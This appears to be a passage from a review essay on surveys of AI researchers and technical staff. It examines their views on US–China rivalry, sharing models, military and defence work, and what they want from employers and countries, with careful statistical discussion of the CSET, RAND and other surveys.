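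On a scale from 0 to 5, respondents with North American degrees rated sharing trained models 3.16 on average, close to "encouraged to share". Those with Asian degrees rated it 4.04, where 4 means that researchers need "a very strong reason not to share". The groups had only 34 and 45 members, but the gap of nearly 0.9 is about twice its margin of error, so it is more reliable than the gap on surveillance.

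A geopolitical motive would fit this result, since North American laboratories had more to lose in 2019 by giving models away. A commercial motive would fit too, because a company cannot easily sell what it has published. Concern about misuse could also explain the result, without any rivalry. OpenAI had spent much of 2019 releasing its text generator GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of malicious use, and the resulting argument was fresh in respondents' minds. The question did not mention any country or competitor, so the answers cannot distinguish these reasons.

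### Newer polls of AI researchers

Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers three years before the release of ChatGPT, when there was much less public talk of an AI race. More recent surveys have reached more researchers but included few questions about nations.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. In her introduction, the society's president, Francesca Rossi, wrote that companies and countries "compete fiercely and globally to lead the AI race", and argued that this rivalry made international cooperation in research more necessary. The report, written by a panel of 24 researchers, has 17 chapters, including one on geopolitics. Each chapter summarises answers from a survey of the society's wider community, in which 475 people took part (AAAI, 2025). About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation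 and 19% a corporate research environment. By region, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which mostly concerns robots. The answers on geopolitics therefore come only from people who chose that theme, and they may be more worried or more excited about national rivalry than their colleagues. If as many people chose geopolitics as chose embodied AI, about 147 answered, and the margin of error would be 8 points even before allowing for this self-selection.

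The chapter on ethics and safety has one result on government control. Asked about strategies for making AI safe, 61% of those who answered favoured regulation, 72% technical research and 74% education. The summary does not distinguish regulation by one's own government from an agreement between rival governments. An American who wants Washington to regulate American companies may not want that if China does not regulate its own.

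The much larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London has no question on competition between countries. Pollsters have asked the general public about it more directly. Seth and Quaggin, in *More Americans think China world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, report a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 36% of Americans said China was ahead of the United States in developing AI. It would be worth asking AI researchers the same question, because people's views of how far ahead or behind their country is should affect how strongly they feel pressure to race.

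### Researchers working in China

If anyone has surveyed AI researchers in China about rivalry with the United States, the results are hard to find in English. The largest relevant group in the surveys above is probably the roughly 340 people in China who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which did not ask about rival countries.

The nearest substitute for a survey of Chinese AI researchers is a survey of students. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society. Many of China's future AI researchers will come from these universities, but the students surveyed were not necessarily studying AI, and optimism about AI doesn't show that they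 want to beat another country to it.

A repeat of the 2019 survey would reach far more people in China. In the original, 12% of both respondents and non-respondents worked in Asia, so the shortage of answers from China probably reflects who was publishing at the two conferences rather than a refusal by Chinese researchers to reply. That had changed by 2025, when Tsinghua was the most common author affiliation on the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

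Most of the evidence on Chinese views currently comes from official texts. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports testing requirements that vary with risk and discussion within the United Nations of an international institution to govern AI. Clare, Ibrahim and Richardson (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages. They found enough agreement on AI risks and governance to recommend topics for talks. Tsinghua CISS, an institute at Tsinghua University, writes that unofficial meetings between Chinese and American scientists and policy experts have continued quietly despite the tensions.

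Such sources show what governments and companies are willing to sign, so they are a good starting point for diplomats seeking common ground. They are poor evidence of what an engineer in Hangzhou thinks, because a government can call for cooperation while funding a race, and the scientists who attend unofficial talks are likely to be those who already favour talking.

A survey in China would have to ask which competitors respondents worry about, since a researcher at Alibaba may worry more about another Chinese company than about OpenAI. It would also have to ask whether they want to lead or only to avoid dependence on American technology, and whether they would slow down if American companies did. Social desirability bias could be severe, because respondents may be reluctant to criticise national policy in writing. Some American researchers now have similar reasons for caution. Anonymous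 questionnaires and questions that don't name the government would help, but only if respondents believed they were anonymous.

### Foreign policy experts

Foreign policy experts have answered much more direct questions about AI and the balance of power. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, polled about 350 of them for a project on how AI will reshape the international order by 2035. Its summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, reports that they disagreed on almost everything. But more than 80% expected the governance of AI to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with the technology.

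These experts seem more pessimistic about international control than the conference-paper authors surveyed in 2019, who gave the United Nations and the European Union some of their highest trust scores. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues asked how much respondents would trust organisations if they already had influence over AI, while the Council asked what experts thought would happen. A researcher could trust a body like CERN most and still expect that no government will ever let one run AI. She may feel more race pressure because she thinks the best arrangement is out of reach.

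In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, nearly 70% of the Council's experts expected frontier labs to gain more political leverage from AI than any other kind of nonstate actor. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, had joined the leaders of the Group of Seven at their summit in June 2026. A diplomat may see little difference between an American company's lead and America's, but an employee can see one, because moving to another American company weakens her old employer's position without changing her country's.

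## Surveys of technical staff on defence work

If wanting the United States to stay ahead of its rivals influences what AI staff do, it ought to show in their answers about military projects, because working for the American armed forces is one way to act on that wish. Aiken and colleagues asked about such projects in the spring of 2020, and RAND did so the following winter. Both teams wanted to know how well the Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 represented the wider industry.

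Willingness to do defence work is an imperfect measure of whether staff want American companies to stay ahead. An engineer can take a military contract for the salary or the technical challenge, and can refuse one while still hoping that American companies lead. The reasons people gave therefore matter as much as the totals.

### How CSET ran its survey

Aiken and colleagues held focus groups with six people in San Francisco and nine in Boston in late 2019 to refine their questions. They then emailed about 4,000 AI professionals between March and May 2020, when many were starting to work from home because of the pandemic, and received 160 replies. CSET counted four extra replies in its later comparison, but these would barely change any of the results.

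The team removed the words "defense" and "security" from one of the pilot invitations to find out whether the subject was putting people off. Between 3% and 4% of people replied to each version, which the team took as a sign that this group rarely answers surveys of any kind. But each pilot round went to only about 300 people and drew roughly ten replies, so the test would have missed even a fairly large effect.

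The team also wrote a short version of the questionnaire, covering general willingness, what would increase it, and the survey experiment. About 28% of respondents completed only this version, 42% finished the long one, and 31% answered part of the long one. The number of answers therefore falls from 140 on general attitudes to 118 in the experiment and fewer than 80 on the reasons for and against defence work.

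### Positive, neutral and negative answers

Of the 140 people who said how they felt about working on an AI project with DOD funding, 39% were neutral, 38% positive and 24% negative, according to CSET. Few held extreme views, and more were extremely positive than extremely negative. The margin of error on the neutral and positive shares is about 8 points. The positive share exceeded the negative share by 14 points, slightly more than the margin of error of nearly 13 points on that gap, so supporters probably outnumbered opponents among AI professionals.

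Aiken and colleagues summarise the result by saying that most AI professionals were positive or neutral, though about 62% were neutral or negative. Neutral respondents may have had no opinion, had mixed feelings, or wanted to know what the project was before deciding. The team's experiment suggests that for many it was the last of these, since willingness changed a great deal with the project.

People who had worked for an employer with DOD-funded research were more positive than people who had not, especially if they had worked on that research themselves. This could mean that contact with the military makes engineers like it more, or that engineers who dislike it avoid such employers. People with more trust in the US government were also more positive. Views did not differ significantly between the East and West Coasts, or between companies with more and fewer than 10,000 employees.

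The team also checked federal contracting records and found that 63% of respondents worked at a company that had held a DOD contract since 2015. These respondents were no more positive than the others, probably because many did not know about the contracts or had nothing to do with them. Only 17% of respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects, and only 31% knew more than half the time. Working at a company with military contracts therefore does not necessarily show a preference for military work.

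### Reasons for and against

Aiken and colleagues first let respondents write down the reason they found most convincing for working on a DOD project and the reason they found most convincing for refusing. They then gave respondents lists of benefits and drawbacks and asked which were "personally compelling".

In open-ended answers, about 65% of respondents mentioned the chance to do good, most often for their country. One wrote of "helping protect my country and its citizens". About 40% mentioned research and funding, such as access to military drones or money for work without an immediate commercial use.

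Among the 78 people who chose from the list, interesting problems were the most common choice. A smaller majority picked access to unique resources, and just under half picked civic duty and the chance to influence the DOD. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) cites Catherine Aiken for the finding that the biggest attraction was "cutting-edge research on complex problems", although some respondents were motivated by patriotism.

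The order of the motives thus depends on the format of the question. The team suggests that the list may have had too few options about doing good, or that people may think of doing good first and then, when they see interesting problems on a list, realise that these attract them more. The wording may also have contributed, since a reason can be convincing as an argument without being one's own. An engineer writing for strangers also has some incentive to choose a noble reason, though ticking "interesting problems" would not reflect badly on her. If social desirability bias affected either question, it probably inflated patriotism in the written answers.

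Interest in the technical problems is a separate motive from geopolitics, profit and prestige. An engineer who takes a DOD project because she wants to work with unusual data would be just as happy with data of the same quality from a hospital.

Civic duty was the only listed benefit for which the team found no significant difference between people with positive and negative views of DOD projects. Half of the 34 positive respondents chose advancing the DOD's mission, and none of the 17 negative ones did. Some people who would rather not work with the DOD evidently still feel a duty to their country. With groups this small, only a large difference would have been significant, so civic duty might still matter somewhat more to one group.

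Of the written reasons for refusing, 59% concerned harm, including deaths, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The next most common were about limits on research, such as restrictions on publishing and the paperwork that comes with government money. Seven people wrote that they couldn't think of a convincing reason to refuse.

The question about drawbacks, which 76 people answered, gave a similar result. Discomfort with how the DOD might use the work was the most common choice, and most of those who chose it and ranked their choices ranked it first. It was overwhelmingly the choice of people with negative views. Those with positive views worried more about underfunded projects and security clearances, which only 6% of negative respondents (one person in 17) chose.

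Low prestige and bad reactions from colleagues were among the least common choices. One respondent added "pays less" in the space for other drawbacks. Pay and prestige seem to have had little influence on whether people would refuse a defence project, though few people like to admit they worry about what colleagues think.

### A greater foreign threat

Aiken and colleagues also gave 133 people a list of nine factors and asked which would make them more willing to work on a DOD contract. Across the whole sample, the most popular was the ability to provide a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief. A majority also chose funding for basic research only. Just over 40% chose defensive applications, and similar shares chose stronger DOD commitments on safety and security, and on privacy and bias. Fewer people chose an increased threat to the United States from foreign adversaries, the factor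 closest to the geopolitical motive.

Two factors divided people with positive views of DOD work from people with negative ones.

| Factor that would increase willingness | Positive (53 people) | Negative (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Increased threat to the US from foreign adversaries | 40% | 9% |
| Administrative or non-combat applications | 25% | 45% |

A greater foreign threat would make 21 of the 53 supporters more willing, but only three of the 33 opponents. This 31-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but given the margin of error, its true size could be anywhere from about 14 to 47 points.

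The threat therefore seems to increase willingness mostly among people who were already willing to work for the DOD. If threat were a strong general motive, one would expect it to have more effect on opponents, because their willingness had more room to rise.

A likely explanation is that the opponents' main objection does not get weaker when a rival gets stronger. If war with a foreign power seemed close, an engineer who fears the DOD will use her software to kill people might expect it to do so sooner, while a colleague who already thinks the DOD protects the country would see a reason to help. The opponents were more open to a change in the work itself, and 15 of the 33 said administrative or non-combat projects would make them more willing.

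The answers may also overstate the effect on supporters. People sometimes tick whatever they agree with, so a supporter might have ticked the threat item because it is a good argument for defence work, even if a greater threat would not make them more willing to do it. Respondents in the spring of 2020 had to imagine a greater threat, and a real attack on an ally might have persuaded some of the 30 opponents who did not tick the item.

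The team did not show the results for the neutral respondents separately, although these roughly 47 people might have been the easiest to persuade. The item also does not cover the wish to lead in AI. Someone may be willing to help defend the United States from a hostile state without caring whether the best chatbot is American, or may care about that but want nothing to do with weapons. If the pattern holds for AI development in general, news of Chinese progress would mainly encourage people who already see their work as contributing to national strength.

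In February 2020 the DOD adopted ethical principles for AI, but 67% of respondents were not at all familiar with them. Of the 72 who answered after being offered a link to the principles, over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness, and almost all the rest said the principles increased it.

### The experiment with imaginary contracts

In the experiment, Aiken and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to read about one of five DOD contracts that their employer was considering bidding on. Respondents then said how willing they would be to work on it. The table gives the shares who were very or somewhat willing.

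| Imaginary contract | People | Willing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 21 | 86% |
| Predicting extreme weather for disaster relief with allies | 26 | 81% |
| Augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers | 19 | 42% |
| Headsets for soldiers with allies, and back-office administration | 27 and 25 | about 55% for the two together |

The figure in the last row follows from the team's overall result, in which 64% of all 118 people were willing.

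The gap between the American disaster-relief project and the American battlefield project is 44 points, or 18 people out of 21 against 8 out of 19. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error on a difference between two shares is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups. Here the two terms under the root are about 0.0058 and 0.0128. Their sum is 0.0187, its square root is 0.137, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.27. The margin is therefore about 27 points, and the true gap could plausibly be as small as 17 points or as large as 70.

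The formula is only approximate for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation by counting all the ways the answers could have fallen, gives a probability of about 0.7% that a gap at least this unusual would arise if the project made no difference. So purpose almost certainly matters, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. The result of 86% against 42% doesn't establish that AI professionals are twice as willing to work on one project as the other, since a repeat of the experiment might easily produce 75% against 50%.

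The comparison of all humanitarian with all battlefield conditions is more reliable because it includes more people. Average willingness was 0.9 points higher for humanitarian than for battlefield projects on the team's scale, a statistically significant difference at the 99% level. It was also 0.6 points higher for humanitarian projects than for back-office work. Avoiding combat therefore does not fully explain respondents' preferences, since back-office work has nothing to do with killing.

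The team used only one project for each purpose. Predicting storms and designing headsets call for different skills, and some engineers may have found the weather problem more interesting. Using two or three projects for each purpose would have helped to separate the effect of the purpose from that of the project itself. The headsets are also a mild example of battlefield technology, since they help soldiers but do not select targets. Engineers would presumably have been less willing to build autonomous weapons, which conference authors strongly opposed in the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

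The overall figure of 64% depends heavily on the mix of projects. About 83% of the 47 people who read about disaster relief were willing, compared with about half of the 71 who read about headsets or administration. If the team had replaced the disaster-relief contracts with more military ones, the total would almost certainly have been much lower.

Whether a project was purely American or involved allies made no significant difference. The gap between the two disaster-relief projects was 5 points, with a margin of error of about 21, so the experiment could have missed a moderate preference for one kind. The result is surprising because "global benefit" was popular in the list of nine factors. The team suggests that respondents took that item to mean both worldwide reach and humanitarian purpose, and that the humanitarian purpose attracted them. None of the five contracts mentioned a rival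 country, so the experiment did not test how rivalry affects willingness.

### What respondents would do if their employer bid

After reading about the contract, respondents chose which actions they would consider if their employer bid for it. Overall, 36% would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. The most common choice was to express interest for the disaster-relief contracts and to avoid the project for the headsets. Few respondents considered joining a public protest, speaking out publicly against the bid, or resigning or threatening to resign.

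These answers look milder than those Zhang and colleagues got from conference authors, but that team put the question only to people who opposed a project. Aiken and colleagues asked everyone, and their survey did not include a weapon that chooses its own targets.

The list of actions also offered only two ways to support a bid but several ways to oppose one, ranging from quietly avoiding the project to resigning. Most of the actions people considered for the headset and back-office contracts were against the bid, but that share overstates the share of people against it, because a person with mild doubts could tick several opposing actions while an enthusiast could tick at most two supporting ones.

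A few people do resign. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had left Google DeepMind in protest at its current military contracts. Her departure is compatible with the survey, in which resignation was rare but not absent. Averages can be a poor guide to how much trouble a contract will cause, because a company of thousands can have a serious dispute with its staff even if 98% of them would never leave.

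### How RAND ran its survey

RAND surveyed more than seven times as many people as CSET, and the U.S. Department of Defense (DOD) paid for the survey. In 2020, DOD officials filed a *Supporting Statement* to get approval for it, estimating the cost at $650,000 over 18 months. They argued that most commentary on the divide between the military and the technology industry rested on preconceptions or on anecdotes about individual engineers. They also worried that such a divide could cut the DOD off from the best people and technology.

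The survey covered technical staff at three large Silicon Valley companies, technical staff at defence contractors, and graduates of top-ranked computer science departments, regardless of employer. The comparison was meant to show whether any objections to defence work were specific to the big technology companies or common among software engineers. Few respondents are likely to have been training advanced AI models, so the survey is better evidence about the software industry than about AI developers.

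A separate *Supporting Statement* on statistical methods sets out RAND's plan to find people through advertisements on sites such as LinkedIn and emails to addresses from commercial databases. The researchers hoped for about 3,900 responses and assumed that 10% of those they contacted would reply, adding that this might be too pessimistic. They got 1,178 replies, a rate of 1.1%, which implies that they contacted about 107,000 people.

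RAND's researchers planned to offer no payment, because they thought they could not afford a sum that would tempt such well-paid people. Grace and colleagues later found that $50 substantially raised the response rate among conference authors. The RAND researchers relied on interest in the subject and stressed the debate about AI ethics to attract replies. This risked biasing the sample, since people with strong views on military AI are probably more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues had kept their invitations vague for this reason.

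The plan also contains two mistakes about precision. RAND's researchers wrote that 100 answers would give a margin of error of 5 points for a share near one half, but that is the standard error, and the 95% margin is nearly 10 points. They also wrote that two groups of 100 would have to differ by 19 points for the difference to be significant, but about 14 points would be enough. Nineteen points is roughly how far apart the true shares must be for a survey of that size to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If the three populations in the final survey were of equal size, each had about 390 people and a margin of error of about 5 points, though this is only a rough guide because RAND did not draw its sample at random.

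### RAND's scenarios and the Chinese threat

RAND described ways the US military might use AI and asked respondents how comfortable they were with each. The scenarios varied in distance from the battlefield, destructiveness and how closely people supervised the AI. According to RAND's summary, which an Argentine defence university posted online under the title *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, Silicon Valley staff and computer science graduates were comfortable with a variety of military uses.

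According to CSET's comparison of the two surveys, respondents were most comfortable with protective and non-battlefield uses, such as checking financial transactions, helping after natural disasters, managing military supply chains and using force to intercept unmanned weapons. They were much more concerned when AI was involved in killing people. About 71% were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision. There was also significant concern about AI that recommended lethal force but left the decision to a person.

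RAND's summary adds that about a third of respondents from the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. That is much less than 71%, but the figure is for lethal uses in general, including those under human control. Human control therefore seems to matter a great deal to people who otherwise accept AI in combat.

More than 75% of participants in each of the three populations regarded China and Russia as serious threats to the United States. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use* (Edwards, 2022) reports that more than 66% in each population considered cyberattacks a critical threat. Nearly 90% of participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression.

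More than 75% of respondents saw China as a serious threat, and 71% were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 46% of them held both views.

Concern about China also did little to distinguish people who worked in defence from people who did not. More than 75% of people in both defence companies and Silicon Valley were concerned. If fear of foreign rivals drew engineers into defence companies, one would expect a much higher share there than in Silicon Valley. The two shares could still have differed, for example if one was 77% and the other 95%.

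The groups differed more clearly in military service, with almost 20% of the engineers at defence contractors having served in the armed forces, against less than 2% of respondents from Silicon Valley. Some engineers probably do defence work because they already know the military, and CSET's respondents with DOD experience were likewise more positive about it. Veterans may also be more patriotic, and counting them does not show whether their patriotism came before their service.

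Respondents in RAND's survey trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as they trusted elected officials and heads of federal agencies. An earlier survey by Aiken and colleagues found that more than 75% of AI professionals trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest, while only a minority trusted American technology companies in general that much. These results are compatible if people think their own company is an exception.

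That belief could itself create pressure to race. An engineer who trusts her employer, distrusts its American competitors and distrusts the Chinese government even more has a reason to want her company to be first, whatever she thinks about money or the national interest. That reason applies to racing American companies as well as Chinese ones.

### Comfort and willingness

RAND describes its survey as a way to learn about technical staff's willingness to contribute to the DOD's AI projects. The scenarios, however, measured comfort, which is a judgement about what the military should do with AI rather than a decision about one's own work. The difference matters for predicting who will join a project.

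People can be comfortable with a use of AI without wanting to work on it. RAND's respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with using AI to check accounts and manage supplies, but CSET's respondents were significantly less willing to do back-office work than disaster relief, probably in part because the back-office work sounded dull.

People can also be willing to do work that makes them uncomfortable. An engineer may think that someone will build the system anyway and that she can make it safer. Just under half of the respondents to CSET's question about benefits chose the ability to influence the DOD. Other engineers may need the job or not want to disappoint a manager. So RAND's figure of 71% doesn't measure the share of software engineers who would refuse to build a lethal system without human supervision, which could be higher or lower.

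CSET concludes from the two surveys that most technology professionals were comfortable with DOD projects and willing to work on them. The claim about comfort holds for most of RAND's scenarios, but the evidence for willingness is weaker. In CSET's own survey, only 38% felt positive about DOD projects in general, and the majority who were willing to join a hypothetical contract included many who had read a version about storms and floods.

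The surveys agree more firmly that the purpose of the work matters. In both, disaster relief was popular and uses close to combat were not, even though one survey asked about comfort and the other about willingness, and they recruited people in different ways. Zhang and colleagues found a similar ordering among conference authors, who had a higher response rate. This agreement does not prove that either survey measured the overall level of support correctly. If people with strong views about the military were especially likely to answer both surveys, or to ignore both, the totals could be wrong in the same direction, though the ordering of projects would probably stay the same.

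### Surveys since 2021

RAND's fieldwork ended in April 2021, ten months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. It appears to be the latest large survey of American technical staff about defence work, and there seems to be no comparable survey of AI company staff from 2025 or 2026. The CSET survey is older, with its last responses collected in May 2020, before Anthropic was founded.

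*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes how other large technology companies competed for DOD contracts after Google withdrew from Project Maven, and how Google later returned to the defence market. The study found very little research, beyond individual cases, on how much ethical concerns affect commercial AI companies' willingness to work with the DOD. It notes that some companies cite the concerns of their employees or investors when they avoid defence contracts. They may have other reasons as well. For many technology companies, the DOD is a small customer that requires a lot of paperwork, and staff objections are a more attractive explanation than low profit.

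The missing evidence would be useful now because current disputes are about the terms on which the military uses AI. In February 2026, workers at several large companies urged their employers to side with Anthropic against DOD demands for unrestricted use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). The closest survey evidence is CSET's finding that around 40% of respondents would be more willing to work on DOD projects if the department made stronger commitments on safety or privacy. A limit that a company writes into its own contract might reassure staff more than a DOD commitment, or less if they doubted that anyone would enforce it.

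The closest recent survey, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), covered 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States who were asked about their search for work. The questionnaire first asked which companies they had applied to and what mattered to them in a job, then how concerned they were about five possible uses or effects of their labour, one of which was military. If someone expressed strong concern about military uses but had shown interest in a company with well-known military contracts, such as Alphabet or Amazon, the questionnaire flagged the conflict and asked for an explanation.

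Unlike the CSET and RAND surveys, this design compares respondents' stated objections with their own earlier actions. The order of the questions also limits social desirability bias, because respondents named the companies before they knew that military work would come up. Most of the students prioritised pay, location and workplace culture over ethical and social issues. Those whose applications conflicted with their views often said that they wanted the money or that unethical workplaces were impossible to avoid.

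Abdalla and colleagues recruited respondents through university departments, professors and Reddit forums, and they say the sample is too small to represent computer science students. The main results come from 90 fourth-year students and recent graduates, 61 of them in Canada. A Canadian student's worries about military work may have little to do with the DOD or with American rivalry with China. Job applications are also weak evidence of what students prefer, because applying may take an hour and a student can apply to fifty companies without deciding whether she would accept an offer from any of them.

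## Reasons for choosing an employer, and actual job moves

Taking a job is better evidence of what someone wants than applying for one, because it usually means turning down alternatives. Policy researchers have asked AI researchers what they look for in an employer or a country, and economists, investors and recruitment analysts have tracked where such people moved.

### What AI doctoral graduates want from a job

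For *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (CSET, 2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot surveyed people who had written AI dissertations at top-ranked American universities between 2014 and 2018. They found email addresses for 2,325 of them, and 254 (11%) completed the questionnaire between November 2019 and January 2020.

The team asked respondents to rate how much each factor made a job attractive, which describes their ideal job. Respondents also chose, from the same factors, up to five that had mattered most when they actually decided where to work after their doctorate.

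Between 64% and 70% of respondents rated growth opportunities, professional culture, technical challenges and control over their own research extremely important. About half said the same of salary, location and social impact. Family considerations and access to computing power and data ranked lower. When respondents recalled how they actually chose a job, the leading factors were much the same, but 63% also picked location, and social impact mattered less than it did for their ideal job.

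The results may partly reflect people talking about doing good and then taking the job in the nicer city, but the two question formats also differ. A respondent can rate all nine factors as extremely important, while picking five means leaving some out. Social impact might have done worse on any list that forced a choice.

Salary was in the second tier both times, though not for every group. Among the 69 international graduates working in the United States, 61% picked it as a reason for their first job, against 41% of the 146 US citizens. In the international group, 44% also picked immigration concerns. Immigration law may limit engineers who need a visa to employers that will sponsor one.

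The graduates surveyed were most willing to consider future jobs in academia (75%), despite finding its salaries unattractive, and at large companies (68%). They were least willing to consider government jobs (31%), though these are one of the most direct ways to act on a geopolitical motive. They found government jobs somewhat attractive for their social impact but rated them lowest of all for colleagues, growth and research freedom. Fewer than one in five had ever heard from a recruiter about a government job, so the low figure may partly reflect a lack of recruiting.

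None of the nine factors is about helping one's country stay ahead, winning recognition or being first. "Growth opportunities" could appeal to someone who wants money, a better title or harder problems. Pay ranked below interesting work in the survey, at least for 2019, but the results do not show how the three motives for speed rank.

There seems to be no newer survey of AI doctoral graduates or frontier lab staff that covers pay, colleagues, freedom to publish and mission together. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sponsored a more recent survey of people who do AI-related work. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *New AI workforce faces old system hurdles, study finds*, 68% ranked pay as important, 70% job security and 67% work-life balance, but only 43% were satisfied with their pay. G42 concludes in its own report that pay matters less than cutting-edge projects and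 the freedom to experiment. G42 recruits such people, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

The job-search survey by Abdalla and colleagues let students add considerations of their own, and some wrote in a company's reputation or how useful the job would be for their later career. Reputation is close to the prestige motive, but it also overlaps with the commercial motive, since a famous name on a CV can raise later pay.

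Of the final-year students and recent graduates in that survey, 65% had applied to at least one big technology company. The share was 83% at the universities of Waterloo and Toronto combined, against 40% at Queen's University, also in Ontario. The groups were small, but such a wide gap suggests that classmates' expectations and recruiters' habits, as well as applicants' own values, influence where people apply.

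### Computing power and colleagues

Companies own far more computing power than universities, and many people think this is why researchers leave academia. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a mid-2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States on this question. CSET first published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource Is the Human*.

The team collected addresses for 27,172 authors from 20 leading journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones. If it wrote to everyone on both lists, fewer than 2% replied. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry.

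When asked about the project that had contributed most to their field, some 90% of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, and 52% said the same of large amounts of computing power. If the budget of their current project doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy computing power.

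Talent includes the respondent's own skill, which few people would call unimportant to their best work. The spending question is more convincing because no answer to it flatters the respondent in this way.

According to CSET, most academics in the survey did not see computing power as a major reason to leave for industry. But those who used the most computing power were more likely to call it important, and they are probably the people frontier labs most want to hire. Academics who had already left for more computing power would have appeared in the survey as industry staff. The survey also came before ChatGPT, when far fewer academics wanted to train very large models.

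If skilled people are the scarcest input, researchers have good reason to go where other skilled people work. That would fit the high rating doctoral graduates gave to colleagues. It would also mean that hiring one researcher can attract others to the company.

### Reasons for moving to another country

The 524 conference authors whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 about their trust in governments and companies also answered questions about moving abroad. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) analyses those answers. Respondents could tick as many factors as they liked.

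| Factor in deciding whether to move to a country | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Good professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Friends, family or other personal relations there | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to move | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

The questionnaire's example of a professional opportunity was a job offer from "an attractive organization", which might be one that pays well, is famous, or has the best colleagues and computers. Pay was not a separate option, so the 91% combines commercial and prestige motives with interest in the work.

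Political climate is not a clear sign of the geopolitical motive, because a researcher may avoid a country out of fear for her visa or her freedom to speak, without caring whether that country leads in AI. Respondents living in Asia ticked this factor less often than those living in Europe.

Among respondents who lived outside the United States, 58% put their chance of moving there for work or study within three years above 25%. The United Kingdom came next at 35%. Only 22% of the whole sample neither lived in the United States nor thought they might move there. The country's lead in AI research was probably part of the attraction, since it meant more jobs and colleagues, but wanting to work in the leading country is different from wanting one's own country to lead.

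Expecting a country to lead in science is also not enough to make people want to live there. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 2,314 *Nature* readers, mostly American and European scientists. More than 60% expected China to be producing the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8% said they would move there.

### Putting a price on a preference

Ratings do not show how much of one thing a person would give up for another. If a researcher rates both pay and the freedom to publish as extremely important, her employer still does not know whether it would take an extra $10,000 or $100,000 to persuade her to keep her work secret. Economists try to find the amount that would make her equally happy with a job that lets her publish and a higher-paid one that does not. The extra pay that employers actually offer to make up for an unattractive feature of a job is called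 a compensating differential.

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compares the several job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received before accepting one. This avoids a problem with comparing pay at companies that let scientists publish with pay at companies that don't, which can give the wrong answer because the best scientists tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom.

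Suppose two AI researchers, Anna and Ben, each have two job offers that differ only in pay and in whether the employer lets them publish.

| Researcher | Offer with publishing | Offer without publishing | Offer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $270,000 | $300,000 | With publishing |
| Ben | $180,000 | $200,000 | Without publishing |

Anna's publishing offer was $30,000 lower than her secretive one, and Ben's was $20,000 lower, a difference of 10% of pay in both cases. But employers offered Anna more than Ben because they thought she was better, so the publishing job she accepted paid $70,000 more than the secretive job he accepted. An economist who saw only those two jobs might wrongly conclude that companies pay people extra to publish.

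With many people and many offers, economists can estimate this discount with an equation such as

ln wᵢⱼ = αᵢ + βpᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the pay in the j-th offer to person i, and pᵢⱼ is 1 if that employer allows publishing and 0 if it does not. The term αᵢ, called a fixed effect, is the general level of pay that employers offer person i, and εᵢⱼ covers everything else. The number β measures the discount. In the example, β is the natural logarithm of 0.9, or about −0.105.

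Stern found that job offers with more freedom to do open science paid less, including when he looked only at offers from employers other than universities. This result depended critically on the fixed effects. Biologists who wanted to take part in open science accepted lower pay than others whom employers regarded as equally able.

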